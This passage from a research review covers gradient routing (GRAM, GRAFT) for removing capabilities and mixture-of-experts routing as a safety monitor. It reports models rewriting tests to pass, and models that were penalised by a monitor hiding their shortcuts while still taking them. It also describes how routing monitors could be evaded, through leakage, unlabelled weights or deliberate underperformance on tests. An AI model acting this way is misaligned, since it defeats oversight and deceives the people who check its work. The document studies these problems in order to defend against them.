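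GRAM also works better than filtering or LoRA when labels are missing. The researchers removed half the labels from the data for a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM ran and updated the core and every module on unlabelled batches, while filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general. The removed topics then had a compute ratio of 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 instead of 0.99. To get this result, the researchers had to shrink each module to about an eighth of its usual relative size.

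### Recovery by fine-tuning, and larger models

In the fine-tuning test on the 800-million-parameter models, the attacker had 512 passages from each removed topic, about half a million tokens, and could train on them up to 200 times. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted the attack well, but fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt. This attacker is much weaker than the one in Shilov and colleagues' relearning test. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model.

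They then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training text in proportion. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and the gap between retained and removed capabilities widened as the models grew. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language from any text, while large ones also learn a subject's details, which they can't learn from unrelated text.

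Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post that the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and that larger models are still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms. If a certain level of virology knowledge is dangerous, a large model could exceed it even with the module off.

Resistance to fine-tuning also increased with size, but the test's design partly guarantees this result. The attacker had about half a million tokens at every model size, which is roughly 22% of what the smallest model's baseline was trained on for each topic, but only 0.2% for the largest.

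The results for the largest models are also less certain, because the researchers trained each one only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on retained virology was well above the trend. The researchers attribute this to changing how the software combined gradients from different batches without also adjusting how often restricted text appeared in training. They expect better settings to bring the score back in line with filtering, but they have not repeated the run.

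### Routing misbehaviour during reinforcement learning

In Google's training run with the accidental penalty, a model penalised for shortcuts stopped mentioning them but kept taking them. The same can happen with any imperfect monitor, because penalising what the monitor catches makes whatever it misses more rewarding. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor only to decide which weights to update.

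The GRAFT method freezes an existing model and adds two sets of neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to each feed-forward block. Both are active while the model attempts a task. If a monitor flags the attempt as cheating, only the forget adapter learns from it, with an update twice the usual size. Otherwise both adapters learn. In some batches, the model also trains with only the retain adapter active, on tasks where cheating is impossible. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

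In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by combining a list of numbers to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and the code that tests it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. The monitor caught only tests that always pass and missed other tricks, such as removing the rule that each number may be used once. With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using tests that always pass but removed the single-use rule in about 26% of cases. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped.

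With GRAFT, the full model used the always-pass trick in up to 38% of its attempts, and deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Adding and deleting the same adapters without routing left a cheating rate of about 22%, so the drop to nearly zero depended on routing.

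This experiment doesn't show that the forget adapter can absorb cheating that the monitor misses. The always-pass trick already earned the full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to find other tricks, and the undetected kinds of cheating never became common.

Six smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model test this better. In one, the model answered simple questions and got a small bonus for words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor caught "actually" but not "indeed", and a penalty taught the model to write "indeed" consistently. Across the six experiments, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method, including the kinds the monitor missed. But Ward and colleagues also applied a penalty when the retain adapter worked alone, so routing alone didn't produce these results. GRAFT's models were also often worse at the actual task than those trained with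 a penalty.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, compared with cheating rates of about 30% for both the original model and one trained only on honest attempts, and 80% for one trained without routing.

I think something besides localisation must explain the absence of cheating in the 99 tasks. The original model already cheated on 30% of the tasks, and its weights stayed frozen, so deleting the forget adapter could not have removed that tendency. The retain adapter must have learned to counteract it, perhaps because the forget adapter was pushing towards cheating throughout training. The result also comes from a single training run, and with only 99 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Without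 the instruction to cheat, the cheating rate was below 5% for most methods, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did.

The evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each example would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. They found that unlabeled Spanish text would mainly change the weights set aside for Spanish. But they measured this in a model trained with perfect labels, so it doesn't show what happens when labels are missing. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar separation in their small experiments and did not find a strong one. Routing has repeatedly outperformed filtering when labels are incomplete, but it isn't yet clear why.

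### What stays in the shared weights

Deleting a module stops its weights from affecting the model's output, but the model can keep the capability if the remaining weights have learned it too. They can learn it from unlabelled text or, in GRAM, from the restricted batches that auxiliary spread lets through.

Virology text can also influence the core indirectly. It changes the virology module, which is sometimes active while the core learns from general text. The module's output then affects the prediction error and therefore the core's update. This can happen even if auxiliary spread is 0 and every label is correct. It doesn't seem to matter much in practice, since running modules more often on general text slightly lowered the scores on removed topics. But it means that blocking the direct updates can't provide non-interference between the restricted text and the core.

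All these methods also need someone to name the capability in advance and label a reasonable share of the examples. This is feasible for virology but much harder for a tendency to deceive, which has no clear subject matter. Shilov and colleagues hid labels at random in their Spanish test, as did Roland and colleagues in theirs. A real classifier is more likely to miss one kind of text consistently, such as papers in a particular language. GRAFT's monitors did have consistent blind spots, but they were simple rules that the researchers designed, and the environments were ones where penalties were known to fail.

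Even perfect labels would not help if the model can build a harmful skill from harmless ones. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to make them is general biology. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, the cybersecurity module learned from 40 million tokens of research papers, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of code. The core of a much larger model divided the same way could probably find security flaws just by being good at reading code. Moving all the code into the module would remove that ability from the core, along with most of what makes it useful to programmers.

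Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. In a forum discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues respond that the developer of a closed model can watch for such material, and that an attacker needs more computation to have the model work through it than to simply ask. That is a fair answer for models that run on the developer's servers, but it doesn't apply to models with downloadable weights, where the developer can't see the prompts and the attacker can fine-tune freely.

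Apart from GRAFT, these studies measured how well a model predicts text on a subject, not whether it can help someone do something dangerous. A model could become worse at predicting virology papers and still answer the few dangerous questions well. No one has tested whether GRAM's separation survives instruction tuning, which could teach the core to make better use of whatever it has learned. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it isn't sure it ever will.

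## Using expert routing as a monitoring signal

In GRAM, the developer decides which modules run. In an ordinary mixture of experts, a learned router selects experts for every token, and software can record these selections with almost no overhead. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, uses two of eight experts in each of its 32 layers. Each layer has 28 possible pairs, so the record can hold up to 32 × log₂ 28 ≈ 154 bits per token, about ten times as much as the token itself. The record also doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it is hard to interpret, because nobody specified what each expert should do.

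### Ordinary models and harmful requests

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared the experts that Mixtral used for ten benign prompts and ten harmful ones. The model has 256 experts, eight per layer. Siddiky measured each expert's share of the selections in its layer, and classed an expert as shared if its average share differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two groups of prompts. Of the 256 experts, 216 were shared. Of the other 40, 22 had a higher average share for benign prompts and 18 had a higher average share for harmful ones.

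Each group had only ten prompts, so some of those 40 preferences may be due to the particular prompts chosen. The rule can also miss real differences. An average expert gets 12.5% of the selections in its layer, so one whose share rises from 10% to 14% still counts as shared, although the model uses it 40% more. The study gives little reason to expect that a few experts handle harmful requests, but it doesn't show that routing is the same for both groups.

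Small differences in routing can add up across experts. Suppose routing to each of 100 experts differs between harmful and benign prompts by only a fifth of a standard deviation, too little to notice in any one expert. If the differences are independent, their sum differs by 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations, and a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one 92% of the time.

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, built a detector that combines evidence in this way. They wanted a regulator to be able to audit a cloud service without seeing what users write, so they counted the GPU threads launched for each expert while the model read the prompt, instead of using the router's own log. The thread count rises in proportion to the number of tokens the expert receives. For each layer, the detector takes every expert's share of the work and a few summary figures, such as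 how evenly the work is spread. A simple linear classifier turns these numbers into a risk score.

The researchers tested four open models on two types of chip. Each time, they trained the detector on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on one it had not seen. The detector scored a harmful prompt higher than a benign one between 91.9% and 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy at the standard threshold was between 84.6% and 98.5%.

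Lv and colleagues don't report false alarm rates, but we can calculate them from their other figures if each test had equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. The calculated rates below are for GPT-OSS-20B on one of the chips.

| Unseen collection | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 86.7% | 0.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | 3.5% |
| HarmBench | 98.5% | 16.5% |
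| CatHarmfulQA | 91.1% | 20.4% |

The detector ranks prompts well on unfamiliar collections, but the same threshold produces over 30 times as many false alarms on one collection as on another. Most users are harmless, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the AdvBench rates give about seven false alarms for each correct one, and the CatHarmfulQA rates give more than 220. Ordinary traffic could produce fewer false alarms, since the benign prompts in these tests closely resemble harmful ones, but the researchers didn't test it.

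Another test used jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. A detector trained on one method of disguise transferred to two others with at least 84.7% accuracy. However, the benign prompts in this test were not disguised, so the detector could have succeeded partly by recognising unusual wording.

Lv and colleagues collected data only while the model read the prompt. Their detector can therefore flag a suspicious request, but it can't detect a model that starts to misbehave halfway through a harmless task. The loss of privacy seems limited. An attacker who tried to reconstruct medical prompts from the thread counts recovered none of the sensitive facts in 54 cases, although the counts gave some indication of whether a prompt was about cancer. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) describes another risk, that routing records can reveal whether a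 particular text was in a model's private fine-tuning data.

### Subject or intent

The benign prompts in RouteScan are harmful prompts with the dangerous words replaced by safe ones. Lv and colleagues argue that this isolates harmful intent, but it also changes the topic. A request to build a bomb differs from a request to build a birdhouse in both intent and topic. A better test would include harmless prompts with dangerous vocabulary, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

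In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by measuring how far routing shifted between pairs of texts, on a scale where 0 means identical routing. Adding a prefix that made the model refuse coding or translation requests shifted routing by 0.035 in one case and 0.010 in the other, while switching between coding and translation shifted it much more. Harmful and benign requests on the same topic differed by 0.101, compared with 0.236 and 0.228 for randomly paired requests. In three models, refusing and obeying the same harmful request also produced more similar routing than refusing two different requests.

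Routing therefore seems to depend mainly on what the text is about. A detector could still pick up the difference of 0.101, though that difference may come from the remaining differences in wording. The comparison between refusing and obeying matters most to an overseer. A routing record may show that a conversation concerns explosives, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model is helping.

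Even the subject of a text is hard to infer from the use of a single expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found the 20 internal features that best predicted when a model would use each expert, and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had one broad subject, its features would fall into one group. In GPT-OSS-20B they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for randomly selected features. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

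Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such mixtures. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering. Developers also usually train the router to keep all the experts about equally busy. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, this training leads the router to spread that text across many experts.

The researchers gave another language model a written description of each GPT-OSS expert and asked it to predict when the expert would be active. Fewer than half of its positive predictions were right. That was better than earlier methods, but a monitor would need far more reliable descriptions to raise an alarm based on a single expert's activity.

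Other studies disagree about how specialised experts are, partly because they measure different things. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use whatever the subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) looks at what experts add to the output and finds narrow specialists in the later layers, such as experts that close brackets in mathematical formatting. Such an expert can process text on any subject and still do one job. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds subject-specific neurons inside experts that handle several subjects, so a record of expert choices also misses some specialisation.

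### Making experts specialise

A model with enough experts doesn't have to combine unrelated subjects. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave each layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so the model builds each expert from two parts, with 512 options for each part:

512 × 512 = 262,144

Many of the resulting experts respond to a single recognisable idea, such as the names of US states or chemical compounds. The word fragment "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian", so these experts respond to meaning as well as spelling.

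To test whether the experts held the knowledge they seemed to, the researchers took a model trained on code and removed the experts it used mainly for one programming language. Removing the Python experts lowered the model's score on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points and its scores on five other languages by 1.1 points on average. Removing the JavaScript experts lowered its JavaScript score by only 9.1 points. The researchers found no subject specialists in OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, by their usual criterion.

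Toxic language was harder to isolate. Removing the 4.1% of experts most closely associated with it reduced the probability of a toxic continuation from 93% to 77% on prompts that invite one, with no loss on general benchmarks. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56%, with a small loss on those benchmarks. A writing style may be spread over more experts than a subject is, which would make it harder to monitor.

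Monet's specialisation lowers its benchmark scores only slightly. The better version of the largest model, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on the same data. But Lasy and colleagues note that making routing readable by adding experts requires more experts than is efficient for the available compute, and more than strong open models typically have.

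*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) combines a very wide network with few active neurons, because such networks tend to develop recognisable features. *EMO* (2026) restricts all the tokens in a document to one small pool of experts. Since a document usually has one subject, groups of experts come to specialise without anyone labelling the data. This approach avoids the cost and ambiguity of labels, but an overseer still has to work out afterwards what each group does.

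Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, try to record why the router made a choice. They give the routers a separate running list of 128 numbers that the experts can't read. Every layer adds an update u to this list, so its effect on a later choice between experts A and B is an exact sum:

preference for A over B = (w_A − w_B) · u₁ + (w_A − w_B) · u₂ + …

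Here w_A and w_B are the weights with which the later router reads the list. If layer 4 contributes 0.9, layer 9 contributes 0.8 and layer 15 contributes −0.2, the list favours A by 1.5, and most of that comes from layers 4 and 9. (The full method also limits how large the numbers can grow, and counts only the change that remains.)

The routers rely on the list. In two small models, when they ignored it, the chosen pair of experts changed in 88% and 70% of cases. The list adds less than 1% to the computation and barely affects how well the models predict text. However, the router also reads the residual stream, and the sum doesn't cover that influence. The numbers also have no human-readable meaning, so an auditor can learn which layer influenced a choice but not what it was responding to.

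### An alarm for strategy combined with dangerous knowledge

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose deciding in advance what some experts are for, because models such as GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads the routing wouldn't rely on what the model writes.

In this design, text first passes through the "commander", a set of ordinary layers in which some experts have labels such as long-term planning, deception or avoiding detection. A router then sends each token to a general module or to a specialist one, such as a module for virology or hacking. These modules span several layers, so they can hold more complex skills than a single expert can. A final set of shared layers, the "interpreter", produces the output.

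The alarm goes off when strategic experts and a dangerous module are both unusually active during a task. Suppose the strategic experts are unusually active in 5% of tasks and the virology module in 0.1%. If the two are unrelated, both will be unusually active in only one task in 20,000, so there will be few enough alarms for people to investigate. The system could also switch off the module, block certain tools or hand the task to a weaker model.

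Legitimate work could also trigger an alarm based on which experts are active. A security tester has to plan an attack, predict how the defenders will react and avoid detection, so a model doing this work properly would set off the alarm. Watts and Sokol also accept that deception experts might be active for innocent reasons, such as judging whether the claims on a web page are true. The alarm would have to compare expert activity during each task with what is normal for that kind of work.

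To train such a model, developers would label the data by the capabilities it involves and make the router follow the labels, at least early in training. Methods like GRAM and selective gradient masking would keep the other parts of the model from learning the same skills. Watts and Sokol would also exempt the dangerous experts from the pressure to use all experts equally. This fits Lasy and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary experts end up with mixed subjects.

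Nobody has built or tested the design. Watts and Sokol call for five experiments.

| Question | Test | Encouraging result |
|---|---|---|
| Does module activity reveal a skill when the model writes no reasoning? | Train a small modular model on artificial tasks | The monitor catches clearly more than one that sees only outputs, with tolerable false alarms |
| Is the skill in its module? | Remove the module | That skill declines and others survive |
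| What does the design cost? | Compare it with an ordinary mixture of experts that uses similar compute | A performance gap ideally below 10% |
| Does the separation survive reinforcement learning? | Penalise the model for using the labelled expert | The skill gets worse instead of moving elsewhere |
| Can developers convert an existing model? | Copy part of a small open model, train it as an expert and merge it back | The other four results still hold |

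These tests are sensible, but none of them directly examines the combined alarm. They could all succeed with a virology module even if the strategic experts turned out to be meaningless. As Watts and Sokol recognise, strategy is harder to isolate because planning and predicting what other people will do also come up in novels, business advice and ordinary conversation. An additional experiment should give the model harmless and harmful tasks, all requiring both strategy and specialist knowledge, and check whether the alarm distinguishes between them.

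### Where the signal could fail

The most obvious weakness is leakage. If the shared layers also learn virology, the model can use that knowledge without activating the module. Watts and Sokol cite GRAM and selective gradient masking as evidence that developers can limit leakage. They also expect the model to tend to use the module anyway, because the module does the job better.

That evidence doesn't show that a learned router would call on the right module whenever the model needed it. In GRAM, the developer switches the modules on, and selective gradient masking has no router to choose when to use the set-aside weights. Monitoring is also more demanding than removal in one respect. A model without its virology module may be too weak to do much harm, but a model that still has it could do the easier steps in the shared layers and use the module only briefly.

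A model could also combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous one. Watts and Sokol think it would be easier for a model trained with their method to use the dangerous module than to work around it. This is plausible for a model with no reason to avoid detection, but less so for one that is trying to.

Reinforcement learning could gradually undo the separation, because it rewards completing the task regardless of which part of the network does it. Watts and Sokol suggest labelling tasks during this stage too, and freezing or masking the parts that shouldn't learn from them. They prefer preventing leakage to testing for it afterwards, since a model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

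They expect a capability loss of around 6%, based on selective gradient masking. That figure comes from a small model with only one removable subject, so it is weak evidence about a model that also has to separate planning from everything else. Companies would also have to accept the loss before pretraining, when they can't yet know how well the alarm will work.

Concentrating safety behaviour in a few experts can also make it fragile, so Watts and Sokol recommend spreading it across the model.

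They warn developers never to penalise a model during training for setting off the monitor. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and loses 2 when its virology module and strategic experts are active together. It can avoid the penalty by giving up the task, which leaves it with 0, or by doing the same work in unlabelled parts of the network, which leaves it with 1. Training favours the second option, which also hides the work from the monitor. The training run at Google that Dragan and Popa reported had a similar result. After a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often but kept taking them.

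Penalties based on the task's label have the opposite effect and make the signal more accurate. If the developer knows that a task requires virology, training can penalise the router for not using the virology module. Penalties can also be hidden. If the alarm stops a task during training and the model therefore gets no reward, the model learns to avoid the alarm just as it would from an explicit penalty. During reinforcement learning, the developer would therefore need to turn off the automatic responses that Watts and Sokol suggest for deployed models, or leave the interrupted tasks out of the training data.
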